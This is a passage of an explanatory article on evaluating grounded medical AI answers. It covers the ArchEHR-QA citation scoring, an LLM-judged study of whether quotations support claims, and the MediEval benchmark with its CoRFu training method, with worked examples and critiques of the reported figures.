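Doctors also follow bad advice that has no citations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given sound advice. According to Chanda and colleagues, studies of this kind presented the advice without supporting evidence, so they can't show whether a citation makes bad advice more convincing.

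Exact quotations would save the doctor from searching a long document, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable by Construction* that an exact quotation can still leave out part of what the claim needs. In the example of drug X, "cut the risk of kidney failure by 30%" could be an exact quotation from the report on drug Y. A system could show the name of the drug and the year of the source beside each quotation, so that a doctor could spot the wrong drug or year without opening the document. The physicians who used CORA could not see the names of the guidelines and the textbook, because the researchers hid them to stop a source's reputation from influencing the ratings.

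## ArchEHR-QA and the scoring of answers against the record

ArchEHR-QA (pronounced "Archer") is a shared task in which many teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers, who work at the US National Library of Medicine, score them on the same test data. People first mark which sentences of a record an answer should cite, so a program can score the citations without a doctor reading every answer.

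### The cases and the labels

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the first edition of the task, which had 20 development cases and 100 test cases. Each case begins with a question based on one posted on a public health forum. The organisers matched it by hand with an excerpt from a hospital note in MIMIC, so the person asking and the patient in the note are different people. In one case, the question is about "him" but the note mentions "her" stent.

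A clinician also wrote a shorter version of each question. The systems received both versions and the excerpt, and had to answer in at most 75 words, citing the excerpt's sentences by number.

Annotators labeled every sentence in the excerpts "essential", "supplementary" or "not-relevant". An answer must cite the essential sentences, may cite the supplementary ones and should not cite the not-relevant ones. The average test excerpt had 26 sentences, of which 6.6 were essential and 5.5 supplementary. Clinicians also wrote a reference answer for each case, with citations.

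### How the scores work

The organisers call their citation score "factuality". Let *C* be the set of sentences that an answer cites and *E* the set that it should cite. Then:

- precision = |*C* ∩ *E*| / |*C*|, the share of cited sentences that belong in *E*
- recall = |*C* ∩ *E*| / |*E*|, the share of *E* that the answer cites
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*E* contains only the essential sentences under strict scoring, and also the supplementary ones under lenient scoring. The ranking uses strict F1, calculated from counts pooled across all cases.

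The second score, "relevance", measures how closely the answer resembles a reference text. It is the average of six standard measures, as Chouhan and Gertz (2025), in *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, explain. BLEU, ROUGE and SARI compare wording, BERTScore compares meaning, AlignScore estimates factual consistency, and MEDCON compares the medical concepts mentioned. The overall score is

overall = (strict F1 + relevance) / 2

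Neither half of the score directly uses medical knowledge from outside the case. The factuality score compares only sentence numbers, and the relevance score compares the answer's text only with the reference. Medical knowledge enters indirectly, through the clinicians who wrote the reference answers and the annotators who chose the essential sentences. The name "factuality" is therefore misleading, because that score measures how well a system selects evidence.

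The task's website, ArchEHR-QA (2025), acknowledges that some questions need general knowledge to answer, but each team had to submit at least one run without giving the model any. The website also warns that the scoring may ignore sentences without a citation. One of its sample answers begins with an uncited sentence saying that medications can sometimes help with bile duct sludge, and the factuality score would have been the same if the sentence had said that they never help.

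### A worked example

The sludge question came from a patient whose doctor had advised an ERCP, a procedure in which doctors pass a flexible camera through the mouth to reach the bile ducts. The patient asked whether medication could have flushed the sludge out instead. In the eight-sentence excerpt, sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 are essential, and 2 and 8 are supplementary. A sample system answer in the overview paper cites 1, 3, 7 and 8:

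| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences it should cite | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Correct citations | 1, 7 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Precision | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Recall | 2/4 = 50% | 3/6 = 50% |
| **F1** | **50%** | **60%** |

The clinician's answer cites sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7. It scores 100% under strict scoring but 80% under lenient scoring, which counts the two optional sentences as missing.

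The sample answer begins with the claim that medication alone may not clear the obstruction, and cites sentence 1 for it. That sentence describes a stent that doctors placed to drain the duct, and doesn't mention medication. The citation still counts as correct because sentence 1 is essential. An answer that cited the same sentence for the opposite claim, that medication would have been enough, would get the same credit.

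The rules set no limit on the number of citations. I estimate from the average counts that a system citing every sentence in every excerpt would have a strict F1 of about 40% and a lenient F1 of about 64%. The lenient score would beat 19 of the 24 teams in the final results, so the organisers were right to rank by strict F1.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the organisers split the task into four parts: rewriting the patient's question, picking out the evidence, writing an answer, and matching each sentence of the clinician's answer to the note. According to *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), the first three parts used 47 new test cases, while the matching part also used the 100 cases from the year before.

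| Test | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, overall | LAMAR | 46.9% |
| 2025, citations (strict F1) | LAMAR | 58.8% |
| 2026, picking evidence (strict F1) | Neural | 63.7% |
| 2026, matching answers to evidence (F1) | BIT.UA-AAUBS | 81.5% |

The 2026 figures come from two Wizwand leaderboards, *Evidence Scoring on ArchEHR-QA* (2026) and *Evidence Alignment on ArchEHR-QA (test)* (2026). The rise from 58.8% to 63.7% may not reflect much progress, because the cases were different and the 2026 systems could pick evidence without writing an answer based on it. Matching evidence to an answer is evidently easier than picking it, since the answer is already written and the system doesn't have to decide what matters.

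*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Irankhah and Fodeh, 2026) reports that the organisers scored the written answers using only the six similarity measures. Irankhah and Fodeh's system, which combined o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, scored 31.0% for its answers, 61.9% for picking evidence and 80.4% for matching. It drafted an answer with citations, then removed the citations when it rewrote the draft. The 2026 scores therefore measure whether a system can find evidence and whether its answer resembles a clinician's, but not whether the evidence it found supports the answer it wrote.

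The 2025 results also depended heavily on the answer key. The organisers first scored the systems using preliminary labels, comparing their answers with the questions and the essential note sentences. After the annotators reconciled their labels, the organisers rescored the systems against the clinicians' answers instead. DMIS Lab fell from first place to nineteenth, mainly because its relevance score dropped from 48.8% to 15.4%. LAMAR's strict precision fell from 60.6% to 49.6% and its recall rose from 53.6% to 72.0%, probably because the annotators moved many sentences from essential to supplementary.

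### What the design does well

Anyone with the labels and the public scoring script can reproduce a factuality score, and a reader needs only the excerpt to look up a citation. The annotators also don't have to settle medical disputes, such as whether ERCP was the only cure. They only need to decide which sentences bear on the sludge question.

The design also helps readers spot invented details about a patient. Suppose an answer says that surgeons removed a patient's gallbladder, but the excerpt never mentions the operation. The system must either leave the claim uncited or cite a sentence that doesn't support it, and a reader can spot either problem. The automatic score is less reliable because it may not penalize the uncited claim, and it counts the bad citation as correct if the cited sentence is essential.

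Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, tried to rule out invented statements altogether by copying sentences from the record word for word. Gemma 3 27B picked the relevant sentences and wrote a template for the answer, and software inserted the sentences into it. This guarantees that the copied sentences come from the record, but the model still writes the words that join them. In the team's example, the answer begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and gives three copied sentences as the reasons. The last is that the patient's wound is healing well, which is in the note but can't be why surgeons operated. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the templates can introduce errors, and recommend checking them.

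### When the cited sentence is wrong

Suppose an ArchEHR-QA case used the metformin note. A patient asks whether she should keep taking the drug, and the excerpt has two essential sentences: (1) her eGFR is 22, and (2) metformin is safe to continue. Three systems answer:

| Answer | Medically sound? | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it is safe to continue [2]. Your eGFR is 22 [1]." | No | 100% |
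| "Your eGFR is 22 [1], and people with an eGFR below 30 should not take metformin." | Yes | 67% |
| "The note says metformin is safe to continue [2], but your eGFR is 22 [1] and the drug label advises against it below 30." | Yes | 100% |

The first answer, which is false, scores higher than the second, which cites only one of the two essential sentences, and ties with the third, which is the most useful. The relevance score might separate the first answer from the third, but which one scores higher depends on the reference answer. If the clinician writing the reference noticed the mistake, it would resemble the third answer. If the clinician trusted the note, it would resemble the first, and the false answer would then score higher on relevance too.

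The organisers planned to have people assess whether the best systems' answers address the question, use the relevant evidence and use general knowledge. Assessors applying these criteria could still miss this error. To catch it, a benchmark would need labels for truth as well as support, as MediEval has, or a separate score for the answer's conclusion.

### Measuring whether a quotation supports a claim

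ArchEHR-QA scores which sentences a system cites. In their study of exact quotations, Zhang and colleagues addressed the harder question of whether the cited text supports the claim attached to it. They had GPT-4o-mini write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Fourteen models received the same retrieved sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, following each claim with a short quotation. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the section. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decided whether the quotation fully supported, partially supported, didn't support or contradicted the claim.

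The strict support rate is the share of claims with a genuine quotation that the judge considered fully supported. The lenient rate adds partial support:

| Model | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 99.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.1% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.8% | 99.4% |

GPT-5-mini had the highest strict rate of the 14 models and Kimi K3 the lowest, yet lenient scoring makes them look the same.

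### Why the judge may not use what it knows

The judge was instructed to use only the quotation as evidence, without outside knowledge. It could read the question to learn which patient a claim was about, but could not count the question as support. When it could not decide between two verdicts, it had to choose the one that gave the claim less credit.

One claim by the model GLM-5.2 listed the doses of two high-intensity statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The doses are standard, but the quotation named the drugs without them, so the judge rated the support as partial. If the judge had been allowed to use its own knowledge, it would probably have passed the claim, even though a reader could not have checked the doses against the quotation. The score would then have partly measured the judge's own knowledge.

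True statements can fail this rule. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, applied a similar rule to discharge summaries from 200 hospital stays. They found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8% of the facts in physicians' summaries, compared with 65.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. A physician writing a discharge summary also records new decisions and follow-up plans, which the earlier notes can't contain, so these figures don't show that the model's summaries were more accurate.

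Zhang and colleagues point out that false statements can also pass if a source is outdated. Their own collection combines a guideline from 2019 with three from 2025 and 2026.

### Four ways to fall short

When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, and didn't contradict it, the judge named one of four shortfalls. Across all 14 models it found 3,145:

| Shortfall | What the claim does | Number |
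|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Makes a point that the quotation doesn't mention | 2,725 |
| Strength inflation | Turns "may consider" into "should" | 293 |
| Scope inflation | Extends advice for one group to a wider one | 115 |
| Causal upgrade | Presents an association as a cause | 12 |

Many of the additions were probably harmless, because the judge usually found the missing support elsewhere in the guideline text that the model had read. Counting that text raised the fully supported share of all Claude Opus 5's claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The lower figure matters to a doctor who reads only the quotation, while the higher one better measures whether the model stuck to its sources.

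But the category also includes more dangerous errors. Under the judge's rules, a claim about different patients from those in the quotation counts as an unsupported addition, not as scope inflation. Telling a woman with an eGFR of 22 that metformin is safe, based on a quotation about mild kidney impairment, would therefore go in the same category as adding a correct statin dose.

### How far to trust the judge

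Two of the study's authors rated 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 91% of the claims (a kappa of 0.85). One agreed with the judge on 91% (0.86) and the other on 89% (0.81). Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had rated fully supported, but of the 30 it had rated partially supported, one author considered four fully supported and the other five. The judge was therefore slightly harsher than the two authors, and the true strict rates may be somewhat higher than those reported, especially for models with many partial verdicts.

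Changing the judge can shift the figures much more. With Grok 4.3 as judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash's strict rate fell from 73.5% to 53.6%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 76.9% to 64.1%. GPT-5-mini still came first and Kimi K3 last, so the top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the percentages.

The strict rate also depended on the instructions. The researchers had originally asked the models for a "short" quotation, which encouraged omissions. When they asked instead for a quotation that supported every point in the claim, the strict rate rose for all 14 models, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5 also tended to write longer claims than GPT-5.4, and longer claims are harder to support in full. But length can't explain the whole difference in their strict rates, because even among claims of fewer than 25 words, Opus 5's rate was 59.3% and GPT-5.4's was 81.0%.

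## How MediEval sorts statements by truth and by support

ArchEHR-QA and the study of quotations measure support but have no label for a claim that is medically wrong. *MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2026) introduced a benchmark that does. Software pairs part of a patient's record with a short statement, such as that omeprazole treats reflux. A model then judges whether the statement is true as general medicine and whether the record supports it, choosing one of four cells for the possible combinations. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2026, a leading language technology conference, according to *ACL 2026* (2026), a report by the researchers' institute in Germany.

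### From hospital codes to medical facts

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a version of the Boston hospital database that also supplied the discharge notes with planted advice. PhysioNet, which distributes the data, counts 546,028 hospital stays by 223,452 people. A stay can have a discharge summary in ordinary prose and separate lists of codes for the patient's diagnoses, procedures and drugs. Qu and Färber turn these into medical facts in three steps:

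1. The software selects the context, which is the text the model will see. A discharge summary typically has about 22 sections, and the software keeps those on diagnoses, procedures, treatments, medical history and the course of the hospital stay. The contexts run from 340 to 2,827 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. It translates the codes. The hospital used one family of codes for diagnoses and procedures (ICD) and another for drugs (NDC). The software maps both to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links more than 60 families of medical vocabularies and gives each concept a single identifier.
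3. It looks up how the concepts are related. UMLS contains links such as "treats" and "is a", which together form a graph with concepts as its points.

For two concepts *h* and *t* in the graph *G*, the software accepts the relations

*R*(*h*, *t*) = { *r* : (*h*, *r*, *t*) ∈ *G*, *d*(*h*, *t*) ≤ 3 }

where *d* is the number of links between them. Paths of two or three links are useful because UMLS often records a treatment for a class of drugs and not for each member. It may have no direct link from lisinopril to high blood pressure, for example, but it does record that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor and that ACE inhibitors treat high blood pressure. The software combines the two links into a fact about lisinopril.

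This kind of inference can make a false statement look true. Beta blockers treat heart failure, for example, but trials have shown a benefit for only some drugs in the class. A gap in the graph could also make the software treat a true statement as false, for instance if UMLS lacked a link between nerve pain and amitriptyline, an antidepressant that doctors often prescribe for it. To reduce such errors, Qu and Färber added plausibility checks and limited the paths to three links, but they acknowledge that some noise remains. In practice, "true" in MediEval means that UMLS connects the two concepts in the right way.

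### The four cells

From each fact, the software makes statements for four cells. The examples below are Qu and Färber's, in simpler wording:

| Cell | How the software makes the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Q1: true, supported | Keeps a fact found in the context | Omeprazole treats reflux. |
| Q2: true, unsupported | Swaps one term for a close relative that the context does not mention | Aluminium hydroxide treats reflux. |
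| Q3: false, supported | Recombines terms from different facts, all of which occur in the context | Atenolol treats reflux. |
| Q4: false, unsupported | Swaps in a distant term | Insulin treats reflux. |

In the Q1 example, the patient has reflux and takes omeprazole for it. Aluminium hydroxide is an antacid that people take for reflux, but it doesn't appear in the record. Atenolol is a blood pressure drug that appears in the record alongside reflux, so a careless reader might connect the two. Insulin is unrelated to reflux and isn't in the record.

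Qu and Färber also call Q2 "Plausible Contradiction", which is misleading. A record that lists omeprazole and doesn't mention aluminium hydroxide doesn't contradict the statement that aluminium hydroxide treats reflux.

### Size and human check

The finished benchmark covers 2,015 hospital stays, one per patient, and has 8,350 medical statements and 37,144 samples, each of which pairs a statement with a context. Qu and Färber used 80% of the samples for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, with the four cells balanced. The test set should therefore have about 3,700 samples, or about 930 per cell.

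MediEval tests whether a drug treats a disease much more often than whether it is contraindicated. About 59% of the samples use the relations "treats" and "may be treated by", while only 1,250 (3%) use the contraindication relation. Yet Qu and Färber introduce the problem with a contraindication example, in which a model has learned that metformin is contraindicated in severe kidney disease but fails to apply this to a patient.

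Keeping one stay per patient prevents the same patient from appearing in both training and test data, but the same fact can still appear in both. Omeprazole and reflux probably occur together in many records, so a model could learn during training that the statement is true and only have to judge in the test whether the record supports it.

Two medically trained annotators independently labelled 200 samples and agreed on 194 (97%, a kappa of about 0.96). For the other six, they used GPT-5 as a sanity check, then made the final decision themselves. All six disagreements were between Q2 (true but unsupported) and Q3 (false but supported), so the annotators disagreed about both truth and support in each case, although Qu and Färber call the distinction subtle.

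This could happen if, for example, a record mentions nerve pain and lists amitriptyline for depression, and the statement is that amitriptyline treats nerve pain. An annotator who knows about this use would call the statement true, and might call it unsupported because the record gives a different reason for the drug. Another might call it false because amitriptyline is an antidepressant, but supported because the record mentions both the drug and nerve pain. The paper doesn't describe the six items, but if this guess is right, the annotators sometimes disagreed about what "supported" meant.

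### Two error rates

Qu and Färber report accuracy and an F1 score for each cell, which combines precision and recall in the same way as in ArchEHR-QA. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the four. They add two rates for errors they consider dangerous:

- Hallucinated Support Rate (HSR) = Q2 statements labelled Q1 / all Q2 statements
- Truth Inversion Rate (TIR) = Q3 statements labelled Q1 / all Q3 statements

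The first is the share of true statements that the model wrongly says the record supports. The second is the share of false statements with familiar terms that it accepts as both true and supported. Suppose a model labels 100 statements from each cell as follows (the counts are invented):

| Correct cell | Labelled Q1 | Labelled Q2 | Labelled Q3 | Labelled Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 85 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
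| Q2 | 20 | 65 | 5 | 10 |
| Q3 | 15 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Q4 | 2 | 13 | 15 | 70 |

Its accuracy is 280/400, or 70%. The HSR is 20/100 = 20%, and the TIR is 15/100 = 15%.

The model called 35 of the 200 false statements true, 20 from Q3 and 15 from Q4. The TIR counts only 15 of them and leaves out the two statements from Q4 that the model labelled Q1. These two are arguably the worst mistakes in the table, since the model got both truth and support wrong.

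Both rates also exclude cases where a model rejects a true and supported statement. A model that never chose Q1 would have an HSR and a TIR of zero, even though it would reject every such statement. The rates are therefore useful only alongside the F1 score for Q1.

### How the models scored

The study covers 15 models released between 2023 and 2025. Qu and Färber fine-tuned the 13 open ones, meaning that they trained them further on MediEval's own training samples. They also gave each one a classification head, a final layer that outputs one of the four labels instead of text. These are some of the results, in percent:

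| Fine-tuned model | Macro-F1 | HSR | TIR | F1 for Q1 | F1 for Q2 | F1 for Q3 | F1 for Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.7 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 65.9 | 60.0 |
| Meditron-70B | 68.0 | 24.8 | 26.3 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 74.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 63.8 | 20.5 | 15.3 | 51.4 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.6 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 77.1 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 28.2 | 21.1 | 83.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 | 60.0 |
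| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3 | 27.3 | 15.8 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 52.2 |

Llama-3.3-70B had the best macro-F1 but still labelled about a fifth of the statements in each of Q2 and Q3 as true and supported. Mixtral scored lower overall but had the lowest of these error rates among the 13 models. Qu and Färber conclude that Mixtral is the safest of the models on these measures, and that a more accurate model is not necessarily safer.

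The general point is sound, but Mixtral is a weak example. Its F1 for Q1 was 51.4%, the lowest of the 13 models. With the same number of statements in each cell, and if it rarely labelled Q4 statements as Q1, it would have recognised only about 47 of every 100 true and supported statements. It may have made fewer dangerous errors mainly because it labelled fewer statements as Q1.

Llama-3.2-1B shows the problem more clearly. Its F1 for Q2 was zero, meaning it identified none of the true but unsupported statements. Yet its HSR was slightly better than that of Llama-3.1-8B, because it labelled most of the Q2 statements false. In a clinic, such a model would tell doctors that sound medical facts are wrong, a mistake that neither error rate measures.

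Models with medical training rejected Q4 statements well, with F1 scores of about 75% or 76%, but they were no better at the harder cells. Meditron-70B had the second-best macro-F1, while the other two medical models scored about 62%.

Some of these figures don't fit together. With cells of equal size, Llama-3.3-70B's error rates imply at least 42 wrong Q1 labels for every 100 real Q1 statements. Even if it labelled all 100 correctly, its F1 for Q1 could be at most 2 × 100 / (100 + 142), or about 83%, but the paper reports 86.7%. Eight of the 13 models also have a truth inversion rate equal to 3, 4, 5 or 6 nineteenths (15.8%, 21.1%, 26.3% or 31.6%), which would be a strange coincidence with about 930 statements in the cell.

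Both oddities would make sense if the rates came from a much smaller sample, with perhaps only 19 Q3 statements. The difference in TIR between Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral would then be about one statement. The other five rates don't fit this pattern, so the explanation is uncertain, but small differences in the table are weak evidence until someone reruns the published code.

### GPT-5 and the cell it never chose

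Qu and Färber prompted GPT-4o and GPT-5 without fine-tuning them, giving each model the context, the statement, definitions of the four cells and an instruction to choose one. GPT-5 had a macro-F1 of 30.4% and GPT-4o 29.1%, far below the open models, which had been trained on nearly 30,000 labelled samples. The scores shouldn't be read as a head-to-head comparison, which Qu and Färber say they did not intend.

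GPT-5 labelled 19.3% of the Q2 statements as Q1, a lower rate than any of the 13 fine-tuned models. GPT-4o did so for 46.7%. Both had a TIR of zero because neither ever chose Q3, which the paper takes as a sign of poor calibration.

That explanation doesn't follow from the formula. The TIR counts Q3 statements labelled Q1, so a model that labelled every statement Q1 would have a TIR of 100% without ever choosing Q3. For the rate to be zero, the GPT models must have put every Q3 statement in Q2 or Q4.

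The results for Q4 are even harder to believe. Both models had an F1 of zero, so they never labelled a Q4 statement correctly. They never chose Q3 either, so they must have put every Q4 statement in Q1 or Q2, the two cells for true statements. GPT-5 would then have labelled claims like "insulin treats reflux" as true every time, a mistake that a model able to answer most medical exam questions would not make so consistently.

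GPT-4o's accuracy is also too high to be consistent with its other scores. If it got everything in Q3 and Q4 wrong and labelled 46.7% of Q2 as Q1, its accuracy on a balanced test set could be at most 38%, but the paper reports 49.3%. The most likely explanation is a mistake in how the researchers sampled the statements, read the models' answers or compiled the table. These results are poor evidence about what GPT-5 knows, and even weaker evidence about the stronger models of 2026.

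### How CoRFu trains a model

Qu and Färber propose Counterfactual Risk-Aware Fine-Tuning (CoRFu) to reduce the dangerous errors. CoRFu extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method in which a model learns from pairs of outputs, one better than the other. Each training example has a context *c*, a preferred statement *y*<sub>w</sub> from Q1 and a rejected statement *y*<sub>l</sub> from another cell. For a patient who takes omeprazole for reflux, *y*<sub>w</sub> might be "omeprazole treats reflux" and *y*<sub>l</sub> "aluminium hydroxide treats reflux".

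The method first calculates a margin *S*:

*S* = β log [ π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*c*) π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*c*) / ( π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*c*) π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*c*) ) ]

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*c*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to *y* in that context, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. The margin is positive if training has moved the model towards the preferred statement and negative if towards the rejected one. The constant β, which Qu and Färber set to 0.1, scales the result.

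The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

*L* = −E[log σ(*S*)] + λ E[**1**(*S* < 0) *S*²]

E is the average over all pairs. The function σ(*S*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*S*</sup>) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks as the margin grows. This term alone is ordinary DPO. In the second term, **1**(*S* < 0) equals 1 when the margin is negative and 0 otherwise. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the margin, but only for pairs that have moved the wrong way. With λ at 0.5, the value used in the study, a single pair contributes:

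| Margin *S* | DPO term | Added penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.5 | 1.81 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 2 | 4.13 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 8 | 12.02 |

Under ordinary DPO, the push to correct a pair levels off as the pair gets worse, because the slope of the first term never exceeds 1. CoRFu's penalty adds a slope of 2λ|*S*|, which has no upper limit, so training concentrates on the worst pairs.

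*S* measures a change from the reference model, so the paper is not quite right that the penalty applies when the model ranks the rejected statement above the preferred one. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected statement four times the probability of the preferred one, and training reduces this to twice the probability. The model still ranks the rejected statement higher, but *S* is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, so there is no penalty.

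The loss also doesn't account for medical risk. If the margins are the same, it penalizes confusing two antacids as much as confusing a treatment with a poison. The choice of pairs is the only way to emphasize the errors that matter.

### What CoRFu achieved

Qu and Färber tried pairing Q1 with each of the other cells separately, with all three mixed together, and with all three in turn. The results are in percent:

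| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: macro-F1 | HSR | TIR | Qwen3-8B: macro-F1 | HSR | TIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.5 | 28.2 | 21.1 | 59.9 | 28.2 | 31.1 |
| DPO, Q1 and Q2 | 59.5 | 32.7 | 27.9 | 51.1 | 22.7 | 4.4 |
| CoRFu, Q1 and Q2 | 77.9 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
| CoRFu, Q1 and Q3 | 72.9 | 20.1 | 11.5 | 53.0 | 22.3 | 8.3 |
| CoRFu, Q1 and Q4 | 69.0 | 19.9 | 17.7 | 50.7 | 18.9 | 7.6 |
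| CoRFu, all mixed | 69.6 | 23.1 | 12.9 | 59.3 | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| CoRFu, one after another | 70.6 | 19.1 | 3.5 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 14.5 |

The best version raised Llama-3.1-8B's macro-F1 from 61.5% to 77.9%, above the score of the larger Llama-3.3-70B, and reduced its TIR to zero. Ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs made the model slightly worse, so the added penalty seems to matter. Values of λ between 0.5 and 1 worked best, and higher values reduced macro-F1 and increased the errors. On Qwen3-8B, only pairing Q1 with Q2 improved macro-F1, and the other four versions scored below the model trained on labels alone.

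The reported macro-F1 of 77.9% is probably an error. An F1 score can't exceed the arithmetic mean of precision and recall, and the same limit applies after averaging over the four cells. The paper reports 77.2% precision and 77.0% recall, so macro-F1 can be at most about 77.1%. The four cell scores also average about 77.1%. The improvement would then be 15.7 points instead of 16.4, which is still large.

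Surprisingly, pairing Q1 with Q2 worked best against truth inversion, even though both statements in such a pair are true. The model can tell them apart by checking whether the drug is in the record, but that doesn't help with atenolol and reflux, which are both there. Pairs of Q1 and Q3 contain the false statements that the TIR measures, yet they left the TIR at 11.5% for Llama and 8.3% for Qwen. Qu and Färber say that contrasting supported and unsupported truths gives the most reliable signal, which describes the result without explaining it.

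Part of the explanation may be that Llama became less likely to choose Q1. Its F1 for Q1 fell from 83.6% to 73.2%, while its other three F1 scores rose. This can't be the full explanation, because its F1 for Q3 rose from 38.2% to 78.9%. If the TIR is based on only 19 statements, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of 10% or more.

Another reason not to use this training for a system that writes answers is that it would teach the system to prefer true statements found in the record to true statements missing from it. In the metformin example, the warning about an eGFR below 30 was useful and true but not supported by the record, so CoRFu's best version would train the system to avoid it.

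### What "False–Supported" means

The record in the atenolol example mentions reflux and atenolol, which the patient takes for high blood pressure, but it doesn't say that atenolol treats reflux. Qu and Färber partly recognise this. They write that the statement "may seem supported" and call such statements superficially supported. The ACL 2026 paper likewise describes truth inversion as accepting a false relationship because its concepts "appear together" in the record.

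The support for Q3 statements is only apparent. A careful reader would find nothing in the record that backs them and would class them as false and unsupported. On that reading, Q3 is just a harder version of Q4, and no statements are both false and truly supported.

A second patient in the paper shows that the difference between Q3 and Q4 can depend on whether a single term appears in the record. She had reflux, and doctors gave her insulin after severe pancreatitis raised her blood sugar. Qu and Färber use the statement "insulin treats reflux" as an example of Q4 for someone whose record doesn't mention insulin. For this patient, the statement would fit the definition of Q3 because both terms occur in her record, even though her record doesn't support it.

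A model that reads carefully could lose marks by labelling the atenolol statement false and unsupported, which is correct in the ordinary sense of "supported" but wrong by MediEval's key. A fine-tuned model learns from thousands of examples that the label depends on whether the terms are present, whereas GPT-5 had only the definitions in its prompt.

Support in Q1 could have a similar weakness. Suppose a record says a patient takes aspirin for a stent and also gets headaches. UMLS presumably links aspirin to headaches, so the statement "aspirin treats headaches" could pass as true and supported, even though the record gives a different reason for the aspirin. Qu and Färber require the fact to be "directly attested" in the context. But they say relations between drugs and diagnoses are hidden in the prose, and they don't explain how the software confirms them.

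The deeper problem is that MediEval compares general medical statements with one patient's record. A doctor's note rarely states that omeprazole treats reflux. At most, it says that a patient took omeprazole. The pancreatitis patient's record adds that her symptoms came back after she switched to it from pantoprazole because of her insurance. "Omeprazole treats reflux" is true in general, and a system could reasonably count it as supported by her record. But if her doctor asked whether omeprazole worked for her, that statement would suggest the wrong answer.

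### The case that is missing

In the metformin note, a doctor writes that the drug is safe for a patient whose eGFR is 22. MediEval cannot turn that sentence into a test item, because its software makes statements from links between concepts in UMLS, and the claim that this patient can safely continue metformin is not one of those links. From this record, the software might produce "metformin treats type 2 diabetes", which is true and supported. It might also produce a statement about metformin and kidney disease, if both terms were in the context. It never checks whether what the doctor wrote is correct.

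The same applies to a wrong penicillin allergy label, because whether a patient is allergic is a fact about her, and UMLS contains no facts about individual patients. MediEval uses the record as the standard for support and UMLS as the standard for truth, but it never checks for disagreements between them. Records do contain false statements, including one in each of the discharge notes with planted advice.

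Researchers could fill the gap by planting errors in the same way, for example by adding the sentence "We started atenolol for her reflux" to the atenolol record. The statement "atenolol treats reflux" would be false either way, but the edited record would truly support it, while the original only appears to. A model that gave both versions the same label would be checking only whether the terms occur. The comparison would also show how often a false sentence in the record changes the model's judgement of what is true.

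### An example with two labels

Qu and Färber discuss only one error at length. It involves the pancreatitis patient and the statement that reflux may be treated with aluminium hydroxide, an antacid. Her record mentions pantoprazole, omeprazole, Tums and Pepcid, but not aluminium hydroxide. Almost all the models failed on this item. Qu and Färber explain that the models inferred support from the words "reflux" and "antacid" and treated different drugs for the same complaint as interchangeable.

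The example has two conflicting labels. Its "Label" line reads "True-Supported" (Q1), but according to the explanation below it, the drug is not in the record and the statement "is therefore labeled as Q2", true and unsupported. "True-Supported" may be the answer that most models gave, or a misprint. If it were the label in the dataset, the models that answered Q1 would have matched an incorrect key.

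Q2 is the right label for the specific drug, but the mistake is understandable because Tums is also an antacid and the patient had taken it for her symptoms. According to the record, Tums gave her no relief, which a doctor deciding what to try next would find more useful than either label.

### Judging statements and writing answers

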